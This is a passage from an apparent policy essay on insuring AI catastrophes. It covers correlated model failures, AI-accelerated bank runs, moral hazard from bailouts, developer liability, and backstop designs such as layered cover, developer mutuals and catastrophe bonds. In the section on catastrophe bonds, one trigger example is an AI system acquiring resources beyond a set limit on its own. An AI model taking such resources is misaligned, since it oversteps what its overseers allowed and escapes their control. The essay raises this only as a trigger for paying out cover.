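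Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that silent coverage, under policies that don't mention AI, already pays for many AI losses. They expect policies written for AI to grow from a small start, as cyber insurance did. The US cyber insurance market is now worth $16.6 billion. They also want courts and insurers to treat each kind of liability separately, so that uncertainty about one kind need not affect cover for injuries or property damage.

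Abraham and Sharkey predict that insurers will expand AI cover, and for everyday accidents they are probably right. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines. But silent coverage will pay for less if insurers use their new exclusions, and explicit cover may mature slowly, as cyber insurance did over about 20 years. Their argument is weakest for a loss that hits many policyholders at once, because a market that can pay thousands of separate claims over a year may be unable to pay them all in the same week.

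### The developers' own money

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The company told investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm AI could cause, Zeballos-Roig reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic expects such an event. But it is consistent with what Kalinich said about capacity.

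Anthropic has already had to pay part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had used, because its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses for someone else. EconoFact notes that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for future claims, which would leave shareholders to bear those losses alone.

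Anthropic's shareholders could absorb large losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has about $131 billion on hand, over 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover.

| Source of private money | Roughly how much | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist AI policy | $25–50 million | The limit applies to each customer |
| OpenAI's reported insurance | $300 million | Sources dispute the figure |
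| Private insurers together | Low tens of billions | A loss this size would strain them |
| Anthropic's funds | $131 billion | The company needs the money for other things |

The last row is the least dependable. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. If a disaster bankrupted the company, the victims would normally rank alongside its other unsecured creditors, including suppliers. Suppose victims were owed $200 billion, other unsecured creditors claimed $300 billion, and the company still had its $131 billion. Each creditor would get about 26 cents on the dollar, so the victims would receive about $52 billion and bear the other $148 billion.

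In practice less than $131 billion might remain. An accident on that scale would also drive away customers and investors, leaving the developer with less money to pay damages. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could order. Anthropic can clearly pay a copyright claim, but any developer would be judgment-proof against a claim for a trillion dollars.

### One faulty model, thousands of firms

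A simple example shows why insurers worry about many firms using the same AI model. Suppose an insurer sells $5 million of AI cover to each of 10,000 firms, and each firm has a 1% chance of a total loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims a year, totaling $500 million, and will very rarely receive more than 130 claims.

Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that hits them all. The average cost is still $500 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $50 billion in the other. It would need to keep 100 times its expected annual claims available, which few insurers could do at a price customers would pay.

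Trout and colleagues, who want a large AI insurance market, think policies worth billions of dollars per company are achievable by 2030. But they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from the failure of a model provider.

A shared fault can be legal as well as technical. The RAND researchers point out that a single court ruling could make a common use of AI unlawful and expose many companies to claims at once. Attackers could also exploit the same weakness in many systems.

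In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. This is the closest real event to an AI catastrophe, though it did not involve an AI model. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this. Companies and their customers bore most of the cost without a public rescue.

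Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cause several trillion dollars in lost output, nearly 20 times as much. They rely on cyberattack scenarios and a comparison with 11 September 2001.

The comparison with 2001 supports a total loss much smaller than $3 trillion. In the cited figures, the total loss in 2001 was about 2.7 times the direct loss ($150 billion against $56 billion). At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total loss of about $270 billion, while a loss of $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30.

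Cyber scenarios can produce such ratios because they assume that an essential service fails and many businesses cannot work without it. In 2023 Lloyd's published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Businesses may come to depend on AI in the same way, particularly if three companies continue to supply most of the models. So a loss of several trillion dollars is possible, but its size would depend much more on how quickly businesses could switch to another model or go back to older methods than on the direct damage.

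The American government could easily afford the direct damage. At $100 billion, it would be about 0.3% of a year's output, compared with 3.7% for the savings and loan collapse. The government might also prevent some of the wider loss by keeping insurance available, as it did for airlines in 2001. That would help businesses that had stopped using AI only because they had lost their insurance. Others would have stopped because the model was unsafe, and a guarantee would not make it sensible to resume using it. Officials would have to tell these cases apart, much as a central bank has to tell an illiquid bank from an insolvent one.

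Countries other than the United States would be in a weaker position. A fault in an American model could halt work at firms in Dublin or Nairobi, but American taxpayers would have little reason to compensate them. TRIA, for example, is mostly limited to losses within the United States. A country that relied heavily on foreign models might have to pay for damage from an industry it neither taxed nor regulated.

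### Runs at machine speed

If banks and investment funds use similar AI systems, a fault or a false alarm could become a financial panic. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, explain that financial firms normally try to maximise profit, but in a crisis they try to survive, often by selling assets and hoarding cash before others do. AI systems can detect signs of trouble and act on them in seconds. They also monitor each other's trades, so when one system sells, the others may treat the sale as a sign of trouble. Many come from the same few suppliers and learn from similar data, so they are likely to react in the same way.

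A crisis that once took days or weeks could then unfold in minutes or hours. No such crisis has happened yet, and Danielsson and Uthemann rely mainly on reasoning about how these systems behave. Their account is still quite plausible, because it describes the same kind of bank run that Diamond and Dybvig modeled, except that the depositors act faster.

Human depositors can already withdraw money almost too fast for emergency lending to keep up. During the run on 9 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank expected customers to withdraw $100 billion the next day and tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve was willing to lend against good collateral, but the bank had not made the practical arrangements beforehand and could not move enough collateral there in time.

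Danielsson and Uthemann think that existing crisis facilities will probably be too slow, because most depend on human decisions and some on committee meetings. They also doubt the value of requiring banks to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals if AI comes to manage the banks' cash. They suggest that authorities set up automatic facilities, which could release money while the banks' AI systems were still calculating whether to withdraw funds.

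Automatic rules have worked in share and futures markets. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes as trading programs sold to one another. An exchange's computer paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The pause cost taxpayers nothing, though it would not have helped if the shares had really been worth less.

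An automatic lender would take more risk than an exchange that pauses trading. It might lend billions to an insolvent bank before anyone checked the bank's accounts, or an attacker might trick it into paying out. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, has proposed an arrangement that would reduce the risk of lending to an insolvent bank. Banks would place collateral with the central bank in advance, and the central bank would decide in calm times how much it would lend against each asset. In a run, a computer would only have to release an amount people had already approved.

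Deposit insurance is less vulnerable to speed because the government promises it in advance, so an AI system managing an insured depositor's money has no reason to withdraw it. But American banks hold trillions of dollars in deposits above the insurance limit. AI systems could move much of that money in an afternoon, and if the government wanted to guarantee it, as it did in March 2023, it would have to announce the guarantee before the money moved.

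### If the AI boom ends

A collapse in AI investment would probably unfold over months, giving central banks time to act. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a stock market fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. Governments do not normally compensate shareholders, so nearly all of these losses would fall on the people who owned the shares, including many whose pensions depend on them.

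Shareholder losses do not necessarily cause a financial crisis. The dot-com crash destroyed about $5 trillion of US share value, but the banks survived and the 2001 recession was mild. Mortgage losses did much more damage in 2008 because banks and other heavily indebted firms bore them. The danger from an AI bust therefore depends less on how far share prices fall than on how much borrowed money has gone into AI and who lent it.

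Suppose a data centre costs 100, of which shareholders put in 40 and lenders 60. If demand for AI is lower than expected and the centre is worth only 45, the shareholders lose their 40 and the lenders lose 15. If the lenders are pension funds, they could absorb that 15 by paying out less over many years, but a bank with little equity might fail, and its other customers might then rush to withdraw their money.

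A central bank could lend to banks that were sound but short of cash, and cut interest rates to support the rest of the economy. It could not restore the data centre's value to 100. AI chips are also poorer collateral than Bagehot's railway bonds, since newer chips may outperform them by the time the market recovers.

Losses at a single AI developer could spread to its suppliers and their lenders. Anthropic has committed to spend $800 billion on computing, which is more than Congress authorised for TARP and about 12 times Anthropic's annual revenue, based on the $16.8 billion a quarter that Mowshowitz reports for the summer of 2026. Anthropic will pay over time, and its revenue has been growing very fast, so it may well be able to afford this. If it could not, the companies building data centres for it would lose expected income and might struggle to repay their own lenders.

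The Federal Reserve has less freedom to rescue individual firms than it had in 2008. Since 2010, American law has barred it from using its emergency powers to save a single failing company, though it can still open lending programmes to a whole market. Saving one frontier AI developer would therefore probably require money from Congress. In September 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the first version of TARP, the bank rescue programme, and the Dow Jones index fell 7% that day. The House passed a revised version four days later.

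## Would a public backstop make AI companies take more risk?

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. If the owners of an AI company expect the government to rescue it after a disaster, they have less reason to pay for precautions, even if the government has promised nothing. How much this matters depends on what they would lose without a rescue. In a large enough disaster, their loss would be only a small part of the total harm, even without a rescue.

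### A guarantee as a put option

A put option gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price. Someone who owns a share worth $100 and a put at $90 can't lose more than $10, because whoever sold the put must buy the share for $90 however far it falls. Merton's *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees* (1977) showed that deposit insurance works the same way. If a bank's assets fall below what it owes depositors, the insurer in effect buys the assets for the full amount of the deposits. Economists can therefore use a standard option-pricing formula to estimate what the insurance is worth, as the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains.

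Suppose a bank has assets of 100, fully insured deposits of 90 and equity of 10. It can choose between three investments, each with two equally likely outcomes.

| Investment | Assets afterwards | Average | Shareholders' average share | Insurer's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95 or 105 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Risky | 70 or 130 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Risky and wasteful | 60 or 124 | 92 | 17 | 15 |

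The third investment loses 8 on average, but shareholders prefer it to the safe one because the insurer covers most of the loss if it goes badly. Without insurance, depositors would demand more interest or move their money elsewhere, but insured depositors don't need to check what the bank is doing.

Merton's formula extends this to any range of outcomes. A guarantee that lasts one year is worth

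*D* × N(−*d*₂) − *A* × N(−*d*₁)

where *A* is the value of the bank's assets, *D* is the value today of its deposits, *d*₁ = ln(*A*/*D*)/σ + σ/2, and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ. The volatility σ measures how much the assets' value typically changes in a year, and N gives probabilities from the bell-shaped normal distribution. Roughly, the first term is what the insurer expects to pay depositors, and the second is what it expects to recover from the failed bank's assets.

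The next table applies the formula to the same bank, before and after it loses some of its equity.

| Assets | Equity | Guarantee at 10% volatility | Guarantee at 20% volatility | Gain from doubling the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 95 | 5 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| 90 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the bank does, the gain in the last column goes to shareholders, and it is largest when they have no equity left to lose. This fits how insolvent thrifts gambled with insured deposits in the 1980s.

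McCulloch (1978), in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries*, objected that the formula greatly understates how often large, sudden losses occur. A bank can become deeply insolvent before an examiner has time to close it. He also warned insurers not to treat premiums as spare money in quiet years, because a jump in interest rates might come only once in 10 or 100 years but would then put every bank in trouble. Within a few years, rising rates made hundreds of thrifts insolvent. An insurer of AI disasters would face the same two problems with far less data.

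### When the damages exceed the company's worth

Even without a public guarantee, limited liability gives a company's owners something like a put option against the people the company harms. If the damages exceed the company's assets, the owners can hand over those assets and owe nothing more. The victims bear the remaining losses without having been paid to take that risk.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how people behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and may spend too little on safety.

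Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion can gain $1 billion by skipping a precaution, such as finishing its tests before releasing a model. Skipping it adds a 0.1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of harm.

- Society's expected loss is 0.1% × $5 trillion, or $5 billion.
- The developer's expected loss is 0.1% × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion.

The developer is financially better off skipping the precaution, even though the precaution's expected benefit to society is five times its cost. The threat of damages would change this decision only if the developer were worth more than $1 trillion.

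If the owners were certain that the government would save the company and let them keep their shares, their expected loss would fall from $0.5 billion to zero. In this example they skip the precaution either way, but the prospect of a rescue can change their decision about cheaper precautions. If the same protection cost $300 million, the owners would pay for it if they expected no rescue, but not if they thought a rescue was more than 40% likely.

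A backstop weakens incentives most for accidents that the developer could have paid for itself. If the harm were $400 billion, the developer could pay for all of it, so liability would give it the right incentive, and an expected rescue would remove that incentive completely. For a $5 trillion catastrophe, 90% of the expected harm falls on other people even without a backstop, so a rescue removes only the developer's remaining 10%.

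Shavell found that the problem is less severe if companies are liable only when they have been careless. Suppose the chance of the accident is 0.2% with the precaution and 0.3% without it. If the developer is liable whether or not it was careful, the precaution saves it $0.5 billion, as before. If it is liable only for carelessness, taking the precaution frees it from liability, which saves 0.3% × $500 billion, or $1.5 billion. That is more than the $1 billion cost, so the developer takes the precaution. But this only works if a court can tell which precautions the developer should have taken and whether it took them. Many legal scholars doubt that courts can do this for AI.

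A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance. If the man with $30,000 insures himself for $100,000, 70% of his premium pays for losses that his victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk and can't cover the harm it might do buys no insurance.

Owners may lose more than these sums. The $500 billion is a market value, so it already includes expected future profits, but managers could also lose their jobs and reputations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric. In it, a company that is most likely to be ruined by an accident may take more care than society needs, while one that is most likely to be ruined by low profits takes less care than its assets alone would predict. Frontier developers seem closer to the second case, since they are racing one another and have committed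 to enormous spending.

### What guarantees did to banks

Deposit insurance can make banks safer by preventing runs, or riskier by removing depositors' reason to watch them. The Cato Institute adds that it can keep badly managed banks in business, even if their managers never set out to exploit it. It is hard to tell whether insurance makes banks safer or riskier overall, because governments may introduce it when banks are already becoming riskier.

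*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) uses a setting that largely avoids this problem. Eight American states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917, but banks with a national charter could not join. This let Calomiris and Jaremski compare insured banks with uninsured ones in the same state, and with banks in neighbouring states that had no insurance. Their data cover about 11,000 banks between 1900 and 1920.

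The insured banks lent more of their money, held less cash and kept their capital close to the legal minimum. They also drew deposits away from uninsured competitors. Between 1914 and 1919, when the First World War nearly doubled crop prices, deposits grew by 139% in the four states that adopted insurance first and by 90% in the comparison states. Crop prices fell in the early 1920s, the state insurance systems collapsed, and depositors lost money.

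Nebraska and South Dakota both passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but the insurance did not begin until new laws came into force, in 1911 in Nebraska and 1916 in South Dakota. State banks there gained deposits relative to national banks only after the insurance began, which suggests that the insurance caused the gains, rather than the conditions that led to the laws.

A 2015 paper by Aldunate used a similar method but found that insured banks attracted more deposits without taking more risk or failing more often. Calomiris and Jaremski reply that his paper covers only three pairs of states, one year before insurance and one year after. Their larger sample makes their result more convincing, though a wartime farm boom is an unusual setting for a test.

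German savings banks lost their state guarantees under a 2001 agreement with the European Commission. The economist Reint Gropp and colleagues found that the banks then stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers.

Implied guarantees are harder to study because nobody writes them down. In September 1984 a senior American regulator told Congress that the eleven largest banks were too big to fail. The economists Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found that shares in those banks rose by about 1.3% more than expected, while other banks' shares fell. Viral Acharya and two colleagues later examined bond prices from 1990 to 2012 and found that investors charged most financial firms more interest if they were riskier, but risk made little difference to what the largest firms paid. They estimated that the largest firms saved about 0.3 percentage points a year in interest on average, and more than a full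 point during the financial crisis.

In 2014, GAO tested whether this advantage had lasted by comparing large and small banks' borrowing costs with 42 statistical models. All of them showed that large banks had borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009. For each year from 2011 to 2013, more than half showed that large banks had paid more. Tighter rules after the crisis may have persuaded investors that large banks could fail, or investors may have stopped worrying about failure. GAO's results give some support to the second explanation, because most of the models still predicted that large banks would borrow more cheaply if credit risk returned to its crisis level.

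Cheaper borrowing does not prove that protected banks take more risk. In a study of banks in rich countries, Gropp, Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel found no sign that they did, except among state-owned banks. The protected banks' competitors took much more risk, probably because they faced rivals that could borrow cheaply. If the same happened in AI, a guarantee for one developer could make the others less careful.

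The studies suggest that guarantees encourage risk, especially when supervision is weak. Guarantees work mainly by reassuring lenders, and banks borrow most of their money. But investors who buy shares in a frontier AI developer have no such protection unless they expect a rescue to preserve their shares, and the rescues of 2008 often did not. The evidence from banks therefore applies more directly to the borrowing that pays for data centres than to money raised by selling shares.

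### What Altman, Friar and Sacks said

On 17 October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether AI companies would end up like nuclear power plants, with the federal government as their insurer (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). (In fact, private insurers and the industry now provide most nuclear cover.) Altman replied that the government becomes the insurer of last resort for anything "sufficiently huge", whether or not it has formally agreed to. He expected this to happen with AI, but not that the government would write policies. Cowen said he feared that the government would become the insurer of first resort, and Altman said he didn't want that either.

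On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference about a government "backstop" that would guarantee financing for AI chips and data centres. The guarantee would reduce the cost of the financing and let the company borrow more against its equipment. If lenders charge 10% a year for a data centre loan and 4% for one that the government guarantees, the guarantee saves the borrower $6 billion a year on $100 billion of debt. Most of that saving is the lenders' charge for the risk of default, which taxpayers would now carry.

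Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He said that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

Altman also responded that day, saying that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it made mistakes it could not fix. He said his answer to Cowen had instead been about a catastrophe that only a government could deal with, such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

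Altman was right to separate a company's debts, which Friar had been talking about, from harm to other people, which Cowen had asked about. Sacks refused help with the first but left the second open. A government can compensate a developer's victims without saving the developer, or save the developer without compensating the victims. The table uses the earlier example of a developer worth $500 billion and a $5 trillion accident, and assumes that the developer has no other debts and keeps its value until it pays damages.

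| What the state does afterwards | Most that victims can receive | Owners' expected loss beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Pays victims and takes over the company | $5 trillion | $0.5 billion |
| Pays victims if they agree not to sue | $5 trillion | Nothing |
| Cancels the claims to save the company | Nothing | Nothing |

A developer loses its incentive to be careful when its owners keep their money. Paying the victims does not in itself make it less careful. The third row resembles the 9/11 fund, which required families to give up their right to sue the airlines. That did little harm to the airlines' incentives, because they had not known that Congress would protect them. A developer that could count on such a fund in advance would have less reason to be careful.

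Public help can also save a company money without a formal rescue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* includes emergency containment, relief for victims, and favourable loans or contracts afterwards as forms of this help. It cites the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as a case where such help seems to have been quite limited. The companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and money, but the government appears to have recovered most of its costs. It could do so because the companies, above all BP, could afford to pay.

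### Government stakes in AI companies

In 2026 the debate moved from guarantees to ownership. OpenAI proposed giving the US government 5% of its shares, and Altman suggested that other AI companies follow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Altman said the aim was to let Americans share in the profits from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies. They would pay it in shares, and the government would get voting rights and seats on their boards.

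Sebastian Mallaby, one of the podcast's hosts, suspects that OpenAI's offer had another purpose. He thinks the company is short of money and that a public stake would convince investors that the government supported it and would help it win contracts. He points to the chipmaker Intel, in which the government took a 10% stake in 2025. The Commerce Secretary then reportedly urged other technology companies to buy from Intel, and its share price rose by almost 400%. The rise may have had other causes, and Intel still cut about 15% of its staff. Mallaby's reading is speculative, but investors did respond to a similar signal in 1984, when the regulator told Congress that the largest banks were too big to fail.

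A government stake alone would not change how careful a developer is. If the government owned 5% of the developer in the worked case, the other owners' gain from skipping the precaution would fall from $1 billion to $950 million, and their expected loss from $500 million to $475 million. They would still skip it, as they would if the government owned 50%, when the figures would be $500 million and $250 million. Ownership changes the decision only if the government uses its votes to insist on the precaution, or if investors take the stake as a promise of rescue.

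The votes in Sanders's plan could therefore make AI safer, but they would also create a conflict of interest. A government that owned half of a developer would gain from its growth while deciding how strictly to regulate it. It would also find it harder to let the company fail. After 2008 the government sold its shares in General Motors and AIG within about five years, but nobody has yet explained when it would sell a stake in an AI company.

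### Can anyone believe "no bailout"?

Campaigners have pressed for pledges that taxpayers will not bail out AI companies. These pledges protect taxpayers only if investors believe them. Otherwise, lenders will still charge too little for the risk and owners will still count on help. Officials can easily make such a promise in good times, but in a crisis they have to compare the cost of a rescue with the damage from letting the company fail, and the earlier promise has little influence on their decision. In 2008, the House voted against the bank rescue and reversed itself four days later.

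In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout calls this "charity hazard", in which people take less care because they expect public relief. He argues that a government can't credibly promise to withhold help from a critical industry or from the victims of a major disaster. For this to apply to AI, he says, the disaster must be large enough to force an emergency response, and the government must regard AI companies as too important to lose. He thinks the first condition already holds and the second is becoming more likely, as administrations of both parties come to treat AI as vital to the economy and national security. Trout works for an AI insurer and favours compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the history of bank rescues supports it.

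But Trout also says that a disaster might turn the public against AI, and the government might then restrict the industry instead of rescuing it. Developers who expected such a backlash would have reason to be careful. Trout treats backlash and bailout as alternatives, at least partly, but Japan had both after Fukushima, when nearly all its reactors stopped for years while the state kept TEPCO in business.

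An uncertain rescue may also do less harm than a certain one. If the government might abandon a company whose losses grow too large, the owners have some reason to keep those losses small. An explicit backstop would remove that doubt, but it would let the government set conditions beforehand, such as making the owners bear the first losses or charging a fee that rises with the risk.

The best reason to believe a no-bailout promise is Sacks's argument that rivals would replace a failed developer. Mallaby agrees that the country could probably do without OpenAI. If a company fails because it borrowed too much or its models fell behind, its customers can go elsewhere, and other developers can hire its staff and buy its chips. There is less pressure for a rescue when customers can switch quickly.

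The argument is much weaker if the whole industry is in trouble. A collapse in AI investment would hit every developer, and a catastrophe caused by one model could lead customers and regulators to reject every model. In September 2008 the American government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, saw the panic spread, and agreed to lend AIG $85 billion the next day. A government can let one bank fail if healthy banks can buy it, but not if all the banks are failing together. Acharya and another economist, Tanju Yorulmazer, call this problem "too many to fail". Banks that understand it have a reason to take the same risks as their competitors, since they are more likely to be rescued if they all fail at once, and AI developers could reason the same way.

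## How could a public AI backstop be built?

Any design for a public AI backstop has to settle what event releases the money (the trigger), how much money there is (the capacity), and how to keep giving developers a reason to be careful. The main proposals differ mostly in who pays before the government does and in how to price a disaster that has never happened.

### Layers of private and public money

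Trout and colleagues suggest covering AI catastrophes in layers, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear reactors. Private insurers would pay first, then the frontier developers together, then the government. CSIS recommends the same order, so that federal money adds to the industry's own money instead of replacing it.

Trout and colleagues give figures of about $500 million and $13 billion for the nuclear scheme, and they call the proportions in their AI diagram illustrative. CSIS wrongly credits them with sketching an AI version that has about $500 million in the first layer and the low tens of billions in the second. The right size for the AI layers is still an open question.

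The amounts in the next table, in billions of dollars, are also illustrative. The developer's insurers pay the first $500 million, all frontier developers share the next $19.5 billion, and the government pays the next $980 billion, for a total of $1 trillion.

| Loss | Developer's insurers | All frontier developers | Government | Left to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
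| 200 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 180 | 0 |
| 15,000 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 980 | 14,000 |

A $300 million loss might come from an agent that corrupts the records of a few hundred firms, and a $10 billion loss from an outage about twice as costly as CrowdStrike's. A $200 billion loss would take something like a long failure of the power grid. The loss in the last row is on the scale of a pandemic. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone.

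In that last case, private money covers about 0.1% of the loss and victims bear 93%. If the government's layer had no cap, taxpayers would pay the remaining $14 trillion, which is nearly half of annual national output and about three times what the federal government spent on pandemic relief.

Suppose that in the $200 billion accident, five developers share the industry layer equally, so each owes $3.9 billion, and the one at fault is worth $500 billion. Under ordinary liability law, that developer could have to pay the whole $200 billion, and it could afford to. If Congress also capped its liability, as Price-Anderson does for reactor owners, it would pay only $3.9 billion and a higher insurance premium. The lower layers do keep the industry's own money at stake, as CSIS argues, but 2% of the damage is a small stake for a company that could have paid for all of it.

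A proposal in Lawfare would avoid this by leaving the developer at fault liable for everything it can pay. The other frontier developers would be jointly liable for the rest, much as American insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains that each company would gain from its rivals' safety, and so would have a reason to share tools that make models safer. But in a $5 trillion accident, the other developers would owe $4.5 trillion, which would probably bankrupt them all, including the careful ones.

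Renee Henson's law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also starts from Price-Anderson and adds a pricing model and public oversight. Henson writes about more ordinary uses of AI, such as risk tools in hospitals and self-driving vehicles. Accidents from these uses mostly happen one at a time, so insurers can pool them. Insurers need a government layer much less for them than for a fault in a model that thousands of firms share.

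Supporters of a layered backstop disagree about when to create it. CSIS wants Congress to prepare one but wait for a national database of AI incidents, because nobody can set the layers sensibly without loss data. Trout and colleagues would rather not wait for losses to build up, because insurers abruptly withdrew terrorism cover after 2001. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* suggests politics may decide the timing. It finds that a government backstop has the highest capacity for extreme losses of the options it compares, but the weakest political prospects until an AI disaster forces governments to act.

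A backstop that never had to pay would still have costs other than cash spending, as the free federal guarantee for terrorism insurance does, although CSIS says such a backstop would cost nothing.

### A mutual owned by the developers

The industry layer needs someone to run it, and *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout, and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Frontier developers would share one another's losses through it. The mutual would also enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research.

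Coverage would be triggered when a member was legally liable for certain catastrophic harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes making insurance against these harms compulsory for the few most advanced developers. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because the largest companies would then insure themselves. If developers refused to form a mutual, the government could force insurers to cover them through a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers share risks that none wants to take alone.

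If five developers each committed $10 billion, the mutual could pay $50 billion. Trout and colleagues class any loss above that amount as "societal-scale". In practice the mutual might have less, because an accident could bankrupt the member that caused it, and the others might lose customers just as their contributions came due.

The main attraction of a mutual is that its members would know enough to judge each other's safety and would have a financial reason to do it strictly. Supporters point to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that American reactor owners set up, which has helped the industry police itself. But it pays only for damage to its members' own plants and for the electricity they cannot generate. Because it does not cover harm to the public, it does not show whether a mutual could compensate victims.

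Reactor owners also found cooperation easier than AI developers would. Many sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by telling each other about their mistakes. AI developers compete for the same customers, and they might use shared standards to keep new rivals out. Trout and colleagues reply that a mutual could be independent enough of any single member to act as a real check, and that one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. Japan's whole nuclear industry shut down after Fukushima, which supports the second point. Neither reply addresses the risk that members would keep out new rivals, who would not yet belong to the mutual.

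### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers sometimes pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, proposes the same for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds and keep investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a high rate of interest. If a defined catastrophe happened, the entity would use some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and investors would lose that amount. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond ended.

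Victims would not depend on anyone's ability to raise cash after a disaster, because the money would already be there. The drawback is that there would be little of it. Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand four to six times that amount on top, because the risk is so uncertain. A developer would then pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the cover each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the $50 million would buy roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, particularly if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

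They discuss three possible triggers:

- **A court award.** This is accurate, but victims could wait years for the money.
- **A measurable event**, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. This pays quickly, but it is hard to find a measurement that reliably signals a catastrophe.
- **Total AI losses across the industry.** This avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them.

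They suggest combining the first two. A technical failure would move the money into escrow, where a third party holds it, and a court ruling on liability would release it.

Reti and Weil would tie each company's interest rate to an independent index of its safety practices, to reward careful developers. The reward would be small at first. On $100 million of cover, the difference between a 10% and a 14% rate is $4 million a year, which would hardly affect whether a company takes a precaution that costs hundreds of millions.

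Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, are less enthusiastic about the idea. They note that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, and that investors know far less than developers about what could go wrong. Reti and Weil would require developers to publish risk data and accept outside audits. They add that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors could also stay away because they cannot judge the risk, or because they would probably lose money on the bonds just as their AI shares were falling.

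### A fee for every training run

Mutuals and bonds add to the private money, but they do not set a price for the government's promise. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes to charge developers for it through a compulsory scheme:

1. Before training a model that needs more than a set amount of computing power, a developer pays the government a fee.
2. A government agency estimates how much harm each of several possible disasters would do.
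3. Experts, including the developers themselves, regularly estimate how likely each disaster is for a model of a given size.
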